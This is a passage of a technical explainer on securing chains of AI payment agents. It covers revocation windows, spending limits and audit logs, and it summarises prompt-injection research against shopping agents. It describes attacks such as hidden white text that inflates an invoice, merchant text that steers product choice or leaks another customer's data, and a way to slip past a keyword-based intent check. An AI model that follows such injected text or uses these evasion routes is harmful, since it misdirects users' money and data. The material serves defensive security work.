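Suppose the company publishes a new list every five minutes and lets the bank keep each copy for ten. In the worst case, a revocation at 15:12 would go like this:

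| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:12:00 | The company revokes the payment agent's directive, just after publishing a list |
| 15:16:59 | The bank downloads that list, which still shows the directive as valid |
| 15:17:00 | The company publishes a list that includes the revocation |
| 15:26:59 | The bank's copy expires, and it downloads the new list |

The directive keeps working for almost 15 minutes after the company has revoked it. Write *L* for the directive's remaining lifetime, *P* for the time between publications and *C* for the caching time. If the bank refreshes its copy on time, then

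exposure after revocation ≤ min(*L*, *P* + *C*).

The payment agent's directive expires at 16:30, so without a status list it would work for another 78 minutes. The list reduces this to 15 minutes. If the directive had only five minutes left, it could expire before the bank learned of the revocation, and the list might not help.

Short lifetimes also limit the damage from a theft before anyone notices it, which revocation can't do. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the last token in a chain, and Niyikiza recommends about as long as one tool call takes. However, short lifetimes make agents derive directives more often. They also won't stop a thief who has the payment agent's key if the invoice agent keeps issuing new directives to that key.

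Sweeney avoids the delay by sending every operation through the delegation server, so no agent can act while the server is down. The draft requires the server to invalidate a revoked token within one second and all its descendants within five. It recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes and sets a maximum of an hour. These figures are requirements rather than measurements.

### Limits that apply to each payment

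In 15 minutes, a thief who sent one order for €1,200 every ten seconds could make 90 payments, worth €108,000, each within the directive's limit. Smaller overruns can happen without a thief. If the payment agent makes five payments of €1,200 to A, the bank approves all five, and the company pays €6,000 when the clerk allowed €5,000.

The problem also occurs across *sibling* directives, which share a parent. Three directives of €5,000 each, one for each supplier, would together permit €15,000, as with replacement tokens from a central service.

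The narrowing rule can't limit the total of several payments because it compares single calls. If *n* payments are each at most *m*, their total can be as high as *n* × *m*, and nothing in the directive limits *n*. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't restrict how often an agent makes a permitted call. Asor relies on the issuing infrastructure to limit the number of children, but it can't count them because agents derive them offline.

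A shared counter is the most direct remedy. The bank takes the €5,000 limit from the clerk's envelope and records how much the company has spent under the root directive. The counter must belong to the root directive because an agent can derive any number of new directives below it. The bank must also check and update the counter in one step, or simultaneous orders could exceed the limit. Suppose the bank has already paid €3,600 and two copies of its system each receive an order for €1,200. Both read €3,600, calculate a new total of €4,800 and approve the order, bringing the real total to €6,000.

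If the counter becomes unreachable, the bank must either stop paying or risk overspending. It could give each copy of the system its own €2,500 so both can keep paying during an outage. But then neither could pay a €3,000 invoice, even if the company had spent nothing yet. Two banks would have the same problem with a shared budget, since neither sees what the other has paid.

**Splitting the budget at derivation** removes the need for a shared counter. The invoice agent could assign €1,800 to A, €1,450 to B and €900 to C, leaving €850 in reserve. If A's invoice turns out to be €2,000, the payment agent can't use the reserve until the invoice agent derives another directive. A compromised invoice agent could assign €5,000 to each supplier, and a bank that sees only one of the three chains couldn't tell. Each share must also limit the total paid, because a directive for "up to €1,800 per payment"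 allows several payments of €1,800.

**Single-use directives** permit one payment each. The bank records the directive's identifier and refuses a second order under it. Neither Niyikiza nor Asor defines a constraint for this, so the company and the bank would have to agree on one. They would also have to forbid further derivation, or the payment agent could derive ten directives with new identifiers from a single-use one. Niyikiza's depth limit can prevent this, but Asor's can't because the bank doesn't enforce a limit that an agent has lowered.

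| Remedy | Five payments of €1,200 under one directive | Three siblings of €5,000 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | Stops the fifth | Stops payments at €5,000 in total | Payments depend on the counter being available |
| Budget split | Stops them if the bank counts each share | Prevents them if the agent splits honestly | Money can be stuck in the wrong share |
| Single-use directives | Stops all but the first | Still permits €15,000 | Every payment needs a new directive |

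The bank already handles all the payments, so it should use a shared counter for the clerk's request. Single-use directives for exact amounts also help because they limit what the payment agent can do before the total runs out.

Sweeney's delegation server could also keep such counters, since it sees every operation. The draft's example capability sets "max_calls" to 10. But the draft requires the server to check only that each child capability is a strict subset of its parent. Two children with nine calls each would pass that test and together permit 18 calls, unless the server also counted their calls against the parent's limit.

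### Constraints the bank doesn't recognise

Like AP2, Niyikiza and Asor require the bank to *fail closed*, which means refusing a payment if it doesn't recognise one of the constraints. The company therefore can't use a new constraint until the bank has updated its software.

Each constraint in Asor's draft has a type, such as "max", and a key for the quantity it limits, such as "amount_cents". The draft requires a refusal if the type is unknown but doesn't cover an unknown key. If the invoice agent limits "amount_cents" but the bank's software calls the quantity "amount", the software can interpret "max" but has no value to compare with the limit. A poorly written program might then skip the constraint. The bank should refuse whenever it can't find the value that a constraint limits, as Niyikiza's procedure already does for missing arguments.

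### Refusing or asking the clerk

Refusal isn't the only safe response to a failed check. Requirement R7 of Jiang and colleagues lists five possible responses: deny, degrade, re-confirm, re-negotiate and fall back. For the clerk's payments, they might work like this:

- If a signature is wrong, the bank denies the order. The clerk's approval wouldn't make a forged directive genuine.
- If the total would exceed €5,000, the bank could pay B and C and hold back A, which is a degraded result.
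- If the required approval is missing, the bank can ask the clerk to confirm the order.
- If an invoice is larger than expected, the agent can ask the clerk for a new limit.
- If the agents can't finish by 18:00, the invoices can go back to a person for payment by hand.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a missing check and a violated limit may call for different responses. A missing approval might only mean that a program failed to request it, whereas an order to an unknown account suggests an attack.

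Sweeney describes a way to check back with a user who isn't at the computer. When an agent requests more than the user's policies allow, the delegation server sends an approval request to the user's registered device and issues a token only if the user approves. As with the clerk's original confirmation, the approval has to be tied to the exact order. Niyikiza leaves approvals to future extensions but lists what they should define, including which request data an approval's signature must cover, how fresh the approval must be and whose keys are accepted.

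Warning people too often is risky because they start to approve warnings without reading them. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) call this warning fatigue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* and argue that a system tuned only to avoid machine errors will produce human errors instead.

Their main argument is that a correct refusal can still leave the user with a loss. For example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment and allows it to pay a holding deposit and send the required documents. After the assistant pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. This goes beyond what the user allowed, so a security monitor stops the process. The user forfeits the deposit and is left with an incomplete application and an error message. A person dealing with the agency directly could have negotiated or decided that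 the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that any token with authority to incur a cost should also contain a remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge. The idea comes from the *saga* pattern in database design, which pairs each step of a long process with an action that compensates for it if a later step fails. Existing agent systems keep these actions in the workflow plan, which an agent at another company doesn't receive.Remedies in the token would reach that agent.

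Letting the payment agent cancel orders as a remedy also creates a risk, because a compromised agent can cancel a payment that A is owed. The remedy therefore needs its own limits, for instance that it applies only to orders made under the same directive and only after a later step has failed.

When no remedy can recover a loss, such as a forfeited deposit, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to pause before it aborts and let the user choose which loss to accept. It should show the user what it has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible. They say they don't know how to handle a user who is asleep or offline.

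Bhatia and Neuman also warn that if recovery is too easy, mistakes will have few consequences for developers, who may then weaken the checks that prevent them. To counter this, they suggest that every use of a remedy should permanently count against the reputation of the agent that caused the failure. They present the effect as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems.

The paper makes a good case that stopping an action shouldn't count as success by itself. But letting the user decide has a weakness, as the apartment example also shows. The user receives the agency's demand when refusing it will lose them money, and a dishonest agency could arrange this deliberately by taking the deposit first. Where possible, it is safer to check that the later steps can go ahead before making an irreversible payment. The bank can do this for the clerk by checking the orders for A, B and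 C together before paying any of them.

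## What the checks miss when a language model writes the directive

Suppose supplier A's invoice this week is for €110. Somebody has added a claim, in white text on the white page, that an unpaid balance has raised the amount due to €1,100. The invoice agent's language model can read this text, though a person can't see it. The agent derives a directive to pay A €1,100, and none of the later checks gives the bank a reason to refuse it.

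| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signatures and parent hashes | Valid, because the real invoice agent signed with its own key |
| Narrowing | €1,100 is below the agent's limit of €2,000 per payment |
| Proof of possession | The payment agent signed the same €1,100 that the bank received |
| Attestation | The approved program ran, and the evidence doesn't cover its output |
| Replay | This is the first payment for this invoice |
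| Running total | With €1,450 for B and €900 for C, the total is €3,450 of the permitted €5,000 |

A could have openly billed €1,100, but anyone who compared the bill with the order would have noticed. An invoice with hidden text still looks right to a person.

### After signing, before signing and across rewrites

A signature exposes changes made after signing, but a hidden line in the text the model reads can alter the directive before it is signed. Semantic drift can also change the directive without an attacker. For example, one agent turns "this week's invoices" into "outstanding invoices", the next turns that into "open balances", and the payment agent pays a disputed bill from August.

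| | What changes | Does a signature expose it? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering after signing | The signed directive | Yes | The signature check |
| Manipulation before signing | What the model reads | No | A record that the attacker can't edit |
| Semantic drift | The meaning, over several rewrites | No | The user's original request |

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents, each speaking once, turned product reports into advertising copy. Drift was pervasive, but advertising encourages embellishment, so payment agents may drift less.

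A simple model shows how small losses add up. If each hop preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − *ε*, the share lost after *k* hops is

1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a loss of 3% per hop as an example, which gives a total loss of 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. For the clerk's three agents, it would be 8.7%. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that every hop is equally reliable and that later agents never repair earlier mistakes.

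Measurements of single steps suggest that models often add details nobody asked for. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined search systems in which one model writes requests for another. When OpenAI's GPT-5 was forced to delegate, up to 98% of its requests about books from before its training cutoff specified a medium the user hadn't mentioned. For books from after the cutoff, only 4% to 6% of these additions were correct. Models that searched without delegating also added details, so the handoff isn't the only cause.

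In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents over 20 interactions. The edits were reversible, which let the researchers measure damage without a reference answer. Longer documents, more irrelevant material and more interactions worsened the damage.

The clerk's signed envelope limits drift, since every hop can copy its fields exactly instead of rewording them.

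### Prompt-injection tests of AP2 shopping agents

AP2's mandates protect a purchase once somebody has signed it, so researchers have tried to corrupt purchases before that point. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand. In ten trials without the attack, the agent never favoured an irrelevant product.

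They also posed as a malicious user who wanted another customer's data. The agent disclosed it in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate is wide, from about 6% to 51%.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test on the sample software for AP2 version 0.2. The attacker was a merchant who controlled only the text of product listings.

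| What the merchant's text corrupted | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% |
| The contents, price or payee of the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% |
| The choice between two genuine products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |

These rates are for a practised attacker, because the researchers refined their wording against the undefended agent and reported the results of the final round. The tested models also come from Google's lightest line, although AP2's sample agents use that line by default.

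The attack on the choice between products most resembles the €1,100 invoice. The merchant's text makes a false claim, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a more expensive one has replaced it. Developers can train a model to ignore commands that appear in data, but this text contains none. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the test, and it succeeded far more often on the newer Flash-Lite model than on its predecessor, where the success rate was 23.3%. On one of two models from other companies, it succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Training therefore seems able to help, but Louck and colleagues point out that a buyer cannot specify or verify this resistance.

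Their defence, A-VIP, checks the results and leaves the merchant's text unchanged. The shopping agent records each product and price when the merchant displays them, and A-VIP rejects any cart that doesn't match. It also ties each lookup of payment methods to the user's login session. These checks blocked the first two attacks without refusing any legitimate purchase in the tests. They can't block the third, because a cart with the more expensive product still matches the listing. For that attack, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has set a budget. A false claim could therefore still move someone with a €100 budget from a €60 pair of shoes to a €95 pair without warning.

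The clerk's company could also check payment orders against a record, as long as no language model copies the amounts into it. Many electronic invoices contain the amount as a structured field, which ordinary accounting software can copy into the record when the invoice arrives. If the company's bank connection compared each order with the recorded amount, it would refuse the €1,100 order.

Nobody seems to know how often such attacks happen in practice. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own testbed. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one arrangement of agents, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They require verifiers to enforce the limits in a mandate, but don't assume that those limits represent what the user meant.

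### Binding a call to a stated purpose

Miller (2026), in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, tries to stop an agent from using a valid token for something the user never asked for. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem: an attacker without authority tricks a program that has it. Version 00 of this individual Internet-Draft dates from April and expires on 29 October. For the clerk's request, it would work like this:

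1. The clerk's device writes the intent as a JSON object, hashes it and signs the result.
2. Each agent wraps what it received in another signed layer, which names the next party and may only narrow the scope.
3. An authorization server issues an access token that contains the hash, the permitted scope and a reference to the clerk's signed intent.
4. The payment tool verifies every layer, recomputes the hash from the clerk's object and compares it with the hash in the token.
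5. The tool classifies the requested call by its action, the kinds of data it touches and the tool it uses, and refuses anything outside the scope.

The clerk's object might look like this:

```
{
  "action": "pay_invoices",
  "scope": {
    "actions": ["read", "write"],
    "data": ["finance"],
    "tools": ["invoices.read", "payments.create"]
  },
  "target": "this week's invoices from A, B and C",
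  "constraints": {
    "max_total_cents": 500000,
    "payees": ["A", "B", "C"]
  }
}
```

Free text may not replace this object. Miller wants the user's software to resolve ambiguities before signing, so that later agents don't have to interpret them. However, "target" is a human-readable phrase, and no step checks the call against it.

In the draft's main example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction for the agent to send mail to an attacker. The call fails because "email.send" isn't among the permitted tools. Miller attributes this protection partly to the hash, arguing that the injected instruction creates an intent that doesn't match it. But the tool computes the hash from the user's original object, which the injection doesn't change, so the hashes still match. The hash instead prevents somebody from pairing the token with a different signed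 intent.

The €1,100 payment passes because "payments.create" is on the list. Even the €5,000 limit may not be enforced. The standard check covers actions, data and tools, while amounts and payees go under "constraints". A verifier must ignore any constraint it doesn't understand, unless local policy requires it to understand them. In Miller's example of a bank transfer, the $500 limit and the list of approved vendors are both constraints, so a bank whose software doesn't understand them could follow the draft and send $50,000 to a stranger. AP2 and the drafts by Niyikiza and Asor require the verifier to refuse in this situation. A company that uses ZTIP for payments should require the same, or define the amount as part of the scope with its own narrowing rule.

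Miller acknowledges two other gaps. If someone mislabels a tool that writes data as read-only, the cryptography protects the wrong description. ZTIP also guards against changes made after the user signs, but not against an attacker who controls the signing device. The draft includes test cases for valid and invalid chains but no measurements of how well ZTIP resists prompt injection.

### Checking intent along the chain

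*SentinelAgent* (Patil, April 2026) adds a check of what each agent says it is about to do. It is designed for US federal agencies, where a request for benefits might pass through several agencies and contractors. To delegate a task, an agent asks a central service for a new token. The token contains an identifier, the delegating and receiving agents, the permitted actions, the purpose, the applicable policies, a hash of the parent token, an expiry time and a signature. The prototype uses an HMAC for the signature, so it has the same weaknesses as evidence as any shared-key tag.

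The service enforces seven properties.

| Property | What must hold | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| P1, authority | The new token permits no action that its parent forbids | Deterministic |
| P2, intent | The new task doesn't contradict the user's request | Probabilistic |
| P3, policy | Every policy that applied to the original request still applies | Deterministic |
| P4, reconstruction | An auditor can trace any action back to the user | Deterministic |
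| P5, containment | The service limits what an agent can do after it detects a violation | Deterministic |
| P6, calls | The agent makes only the listed API calls | Deterministic |
| P7, output | The agent returns only the listed types of output | Deterministic |

P5 varies with risk. The service authorizes every high-risk call before it runs, and agents with medium-risk tools check for revocation at intervals, but low-risk tools have no limit until somebody audits them.

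The intent check has three layers. The first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". The second is a small language model trained for *natural language inference*, which means determining whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the model finds a contradiction, the third layer still lets the task through when it contains a harmless word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious one. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker can get past the model by including a harmless word and avoiding the suspicious ones.

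Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with the standard model | 13.3% | 0% |
| API calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Output types | 13.3% | 0% |
| API calls and output types | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The intent check adds nothing to the final score, because the lists of calls and outputs already catch every attack. Patil values it for stopping some attacks before the service issues a token. The check caught 20 attacks, the same number as in the category whose wording contains suspicious keywords.

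Patil then trained the model further on 190 examples of government tasks. In cross-validation, the model caught 88.3% of malicious tasks, up from 1.7%, but also raised false alarms on 12.3% of legitimate ones before the third layer overruled it. The paper's results table lists the 88.3% beside the figures for the 150 attacks, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, so it appears to come from the 190 examples and isn't comparable with the other rows. When Patil reworded attacks to sound harmless, the intent check caught three out of 23.

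The perfect overall score needs similar caution. Patil designed both the defence and the attacks, and acknowledges building each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. The output check in the test compares labels, such as "demographic_profile", instead of examining the content. A further 45 attacks using different techniques, such as altered web paths, also failed. Model checking explored 2.7 million states of the design without finding a violation of the six deterministic properties, which is good evidence about the rules but no evidence about P2.

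The €1,100 payment would pass all three checks. It uses a permitted call, returns an ordinary payment confirmation, and serves the purpose the clerk requested, which is paying A's invoice. Patil concedes that an attack with these features would succeed.

### Signing prompts and their ancestry

In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (February 2026), Rajagopalan and Rao have agents sign the instructions themselves. An *authenticated prompt* contains its text, an identifier, a policy, its parent's signature and the text of the user's original request. The prompt's own signature covers all the security-relevant fields. When one prompt leads to another, the new policy permits only what the parent, the tool and the organisation all permit, keeps all their prohibitions, and adopts the strictest of their other limits. A later prompt therefore cannot regain access to anything an earlier one prohibited.

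The design also protects the agent's memory, meaning its conversation history and intermediate results. After each operation, the software computes

*H*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = SHA-256(*H*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ *σ* ‖ *result*),

where *H*<sub>*n*</sub> is the previous hash, *σ* is the signature on the request for the operation, and ‖ joins the values together. If an attacker inserts "the user is an administrator" into the stored history, the hashes no longer match.

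The hash chain doesn't stop the white text in A's invoice, because that text enters the memory as the genuine result of an authorized operation. The software hashes it with the rest of the invoice, and the chain then protects the false claim from later changes. The invoice agent can sign a new prompt, "Pay A €1,100", that passes the ancestry and policy checks.

An optional fifth layer uses a language model to score how far the current operation has moved from the original request. Keeping the clerk's request with every prompt can help the model detect drift, such as a change from "this week's invoices" to the broader "open balances". But the request doesn't include the correct amount, €110, so comparing it with the payment can't show that €1,100 is wrong.

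Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They call the categories exhaustive but give one representative attack for each and don't report how many attacks or legitimate requests they tried. The category that matters most here is semantic drift, in which an attacker rephrases a forbidden request. They classify the defence against it as cryptographic in one table but describe the language-model layer behind that defence as advisory in another. The second description is more accurate. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that their cryptographic methods don't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

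### Planning before reading the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, in quarantine, extracts information from documents but can't call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools itself. The clerk's plan might look like this:

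```
for supplier in ["A", "B", "C"]:
    invoice = read_invoice(supplier)
    amount = extract_amount(invoice)
    pay(account_on_file(supplier), amount)
```

Hidden text in an invoice can't add supplier D or call another tool, because the privileged model finished the plan without seeing the invoice. It also can't redirect the money, because the plan takes the account from the company's records. This guarantee is stronger than that of a filter for suspicious text, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

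The text can still change the value of "amount", which the quarantined model extracts from the invoice. CaMeL labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and before each call the interpreter applies a policy that can inspect those labels. The company could use such a policy to block automatic payment when the amount comes only from a supplier's document, but this would send all three payments on the clerk's list to a person, because all their amounts come from such documents. A more practical policy would allow automatic payment only if the amount matched the company's purchase order.

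*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Louck and colleagues report that it lowers the task completion rate by several percentage points. The loss probably varies with the task, because a plan made in advance suits the clerk's routine request better than a task whose next step depends on what a document contains.

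CaMeL checks each call against its policies when the call executes. The follow-up, *CaMeLoT*, published in September 2026, also verifies plans before they run, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A company could use such a rule to require the clerk's approval before every payment. *CaMeLoT* also covers *liveness*, the property that something required eventually happens, for example that the agent pays every approved invoice. Neither kind of rule would reveal that A's invoice was really for €110.

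### Can anyone verify intent?

Bhatia and Neuman argue that the phrase "verified intent" combines two questions. One is whether an action followed the rules, such as staying under €5,000, which a program can predict beforehand and confirm afterwards. The other is whether the action did what the user wanted. Intent has no formal definition, and there is no record of the clerk's state of mind to compare with the payment. A similarity score therefore measures a proxy, such as how closely two sentences resemble each other.

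This makes it hard to decide how high a score should be before an agent may act. Developers can adjust the threshold in response to complaints, but users complain only about errors they notice and won't tolerate. If the clerk never notices that the company overpaid A by €990, the payment counts as a success and the threshold stays the same.

Patil calls the delegation chains "intent-verified" in the paper's title but agrees that no deterministic check can verify intent. Patil draws an analogy with Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about behavior for every program, but concedes that this isn't a formal proof for natural language. The paper's examples are more convincing. For instance, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or the sale of data to insurers, and a check that examines only the words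 can't tell which is meant.

Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a plain pass or fail for the rules and a separate, openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's intent. They would require a higher estimate for actions that are harder to undo. They consider the engineering of Mastercard's Verifiable Intent sound but worry that its name will lead auditors and users to think the harder problem of verifying intent has been solved.

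They also warn against passing the estimate from one company to another. If the clerk's company sends the bank a score of 0.93, the bank can't interpret it without the conversation and reasoning behind it, and sending those would expose private information. They consider a bare score worse than none, because engineers may treat it as a fact. They leave open whether a useful summary could be sent without leaking too much.

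Their argument still leaves some intent checks useful. The clerk would immediately recognise a payment of ten times the bill as a mistake, so developers can measure how often a check catches errors that obvious. But they can't assume the same success rate for a phrase like "this week's invoices", whose meaning the clerk may not have decided.

### How far narrow limits help

The usual reply is that a system needn't understand the user's intent to limit the damage from getting it wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that if no hop can widen its authority, the loss at any later hop can't exceed the scope the user first granted. AP2's security documentation relies on the same idea and claims that enforcing a mandate's constraints leaves the worst-case impact "strictly bounded".

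How much this reassures the clerk depends on the limit. The table shows how much the company could overpay A in a single payment on a €110 invoice.

| Limit on the payment | Who or what sets it | Largest overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | The clerk's request | €4,890 |
| €2,000 | The planning agent, before anybody reads the invoice | €1,890 |
| €1,100 | The invoice agent, after reading the hidden text | €990 |
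| €121 | The purchase order for €110, plus a 10% tolerance | €11 |

The third row is no safer than the second, because the attacker chose its limit. If the hidden text had claimed €1,900, the invoice agent would have set the limit to €1,900. A limit protects the company only if the attacker's text can't influence it, so the real bound is €2,000 unless the company uses the purchase order. The bank has to get the €121 from the company's records, or from a directive that a program without a language model derived from those records.

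Someone also has to set the limits that the checks enforce. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no constraints, and that the accompanying software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. In that mode, the main safeguard is the user's own inspection of the cart. The sample agent for purchases made in the user's absence does fill in permitted payees and a range of amounts.

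Spending limits cannot prevent harms that don't involve an amount. When a merchant's text tricked the shopping agent into looking up another customer's payment methods, no cart or mandate existed yet, so no constraint in a mandate could have applied. Louck and colleagues therefore don't let the agent choose the customer. The wallet identifies the user from the login session and returns a single-use token, and the agent has no field in which to name another customer.

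## Testing the protection and keeping evidence

To find out whether a payment system stops tampering, a reviewer has to try it, altering one directive at a time in a test environment with its own keys. The reviewer then sees whether the right check rejects the order and whether the rejection leaves a record that an investigator could use.

### Ten alterations to try

| Alteration | Check that should fail | Record it should leave | What catches it |
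|---|---|---|---|
| Edited field: a new account number for B | Signature | Digest of the directive and the key tried | Cryptography |
| Re-signed wider limit: €20,000 under a €2,000 parent | Narrowing | Both limits and both token identifiers | Comparison of signed fields |
| Wrong parent: the weekly order under the equipment approval | Parent hash | Expected and received digests | Cryptography |
| Missing constraint: a child without a payee list | Narrowing | Name of the missing constraint | Comparison of signed fields |
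| Excess depth: one derivation too many | Depth | Depth and limit | Comparison of signed fields |
| Stolen token: a stranger's key presents it | Possession | Thumbprint of the presenter's key | Cryptography |
| Replay: the same order and proof twice | Proof and payment numbers | Identifier and time of first use | The bank's stored records |
| Summed overspend: five payments of €1,200 | Running total | Total before and after the order | The bank's stored records |
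| Side path: an order sent straight to the payment server | The server's own directive check | Caller's identity and the missing directive | A check at the endpoint |
| Manipulated input: hidden text turns €110 into €1,100 | Match with the purchase order | Both amounts and the invoice | A record outside the chain |

Signatures, hashes and proof of possession cannot detect a replay, an overspend, a side path or manipulated input. A directive with a widened limit, a missing constraint or excess depth can also arrive with valid signatures.

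A test passes only if the refusal comes from the check listed in the table. If the reviewer edits B's account number in a directive that expired yesterday, the bank refuses the order, but it may have done so because of the expiry date, without checking the signature. Each test should therefore start from an order that the bank accepts, change one thing and confirm the reason for the refusal in the log. The bank should also still accept the original order in a fresh test run, so that a system that refuses every order doesn't pass.

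The reviewer also needs the invoice agent's test key, because a wider limit signed with a random key fails the signature check and so does not test narrowing. The manipulated-input test is better done without relying on the model, which may ignore hidden text one day and follow it the next. The reviewer can instead write €1,100 into the directive and check whether any later step in the chain rejects it. Companies that use Asor's format should also test a child signed with the wrong key.

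### What agent frameworks lack by default

A newly installed agent framework would probably fail most of these tests. In *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three frameworks and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling what agents may do.

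They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats: an agent tricked into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an injected prompt that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent that works for another agent). From these they derive eight requirements, R1 to R8, whose numbering doesn't match that of Jiang and colleagues.

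| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | No | Partly |
| Only narrow authority when delegating | No | No |
| Bind tokens to the program that holds them | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived tokens | No | Yes |
| Rotate keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Spread revocations promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident audit log | No | No |
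| Decide outside the model | No | Partly |

Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software. Dantuluri and Sundi built a LangGraph workflow and replaced the model with a script that requested forbidden tools, and the tools ran. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP, they read the 28 July 2026 revision of the specification. The MCP column is the least certain because it conflicts with a second table in the paper, where MCP has no coverage for key rotation or revocation and partial coverage for auditing.

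The three frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems. Developers can add their own checks, and the finding concerns what happens without them. A concurrent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, similarly found that LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit don't check the actual arguments of each call by default.

A good specification doesn't ensure secure deployments. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

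Dantuluri and Sundi then compared nine standards and token formats, including OAuth, DPoP, macaroons and Biscuit, with their own requirements, and none meets them all. By their reading, none fully provides revocation or auditing, so a company has to build both even if it adopts the best available token.

The proposed remedy is an authorization broker, about 160 lines of Python that run outside the model and check every tool call. It blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held an unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

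These numbers show little more than that the broker works as designed. Random forgeries have practically no chance against any sound MAC, so the 200,000 attempts mainly test the code that reads tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the 1.5 depends on how small the simulated tasks were. They haven't released the broker, built it into any of the frameworks or run it with a live model. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The broker would also pay A's inflated €1,100, because that order stays within the delegated task.

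### Violated limits and absent checks

Requirement R6 of Jiang and colleagues covers auditing. They want the evidence to show two kinds of failure. In one, a limit exists and an action violates it. In the other, an expected check is absent, which they call a silent failure. The records for two faulty payments might look like this:

```
{ "order": "B-77-2", "check": "running_total",
  "limit": 500000, "value": 560000, "outcome": "paid" }

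{ "order": "A-31", "check": "clerk_approval",
  "result": "no record found", "outcome": "paid" }
```

A program can find the first failure by comparing two numbers in the bank's log. The log contains nothing to compare for the second. If the bank records only refusals, its log looks the same whether the approval check passed or never ran.

The bank therefore has to log successful checks too. A separate program then compares the log with a list of the checks that each type of payment requires, and writes the "no record found" entry itself. The list should come from the bank's policy. If it came from the payment software, an update that dropped the approval check could drop it from the list as well.

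Investigators also have to combine records from the planning agent's vendor, the clerk's company and the bank. If each uses its own format, a check that seems to be missing may just be recorded under a different name. Jiang and colleagues suggest a shared format, such as OpenTelemetry's, but don't require a particular one. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software, and its conventions for generative AI are still experimental.

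### Hashing what each agent receives and produces

A log is weak evidence if a suspect can edit it. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, propose a log in which later edits can be detected. Version 00 of this Internet-Draft, dated 18 March, expired on 19 September, and no later version seems to have appeared. Despite its name, the *intent chain* records what each program received and produced, not what the user meant.

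Every agent adds an entry, and so does every filter that checks or rewrites text between agents. An entry contains:

- the program's identity and the time
- a SHA-256 hash of its input
- a SHA-256 hash of its output
- whether somebody could reproduce the output from the input
- a signature over a digest of the fields above.

The output hash of each entry must equal the input hash of the next one. If a filter follows fixed rules, its entry also includes a hash of those rules, so an investigator can run the filter again and compare the results. A language model's output isn't reproducible in this way.

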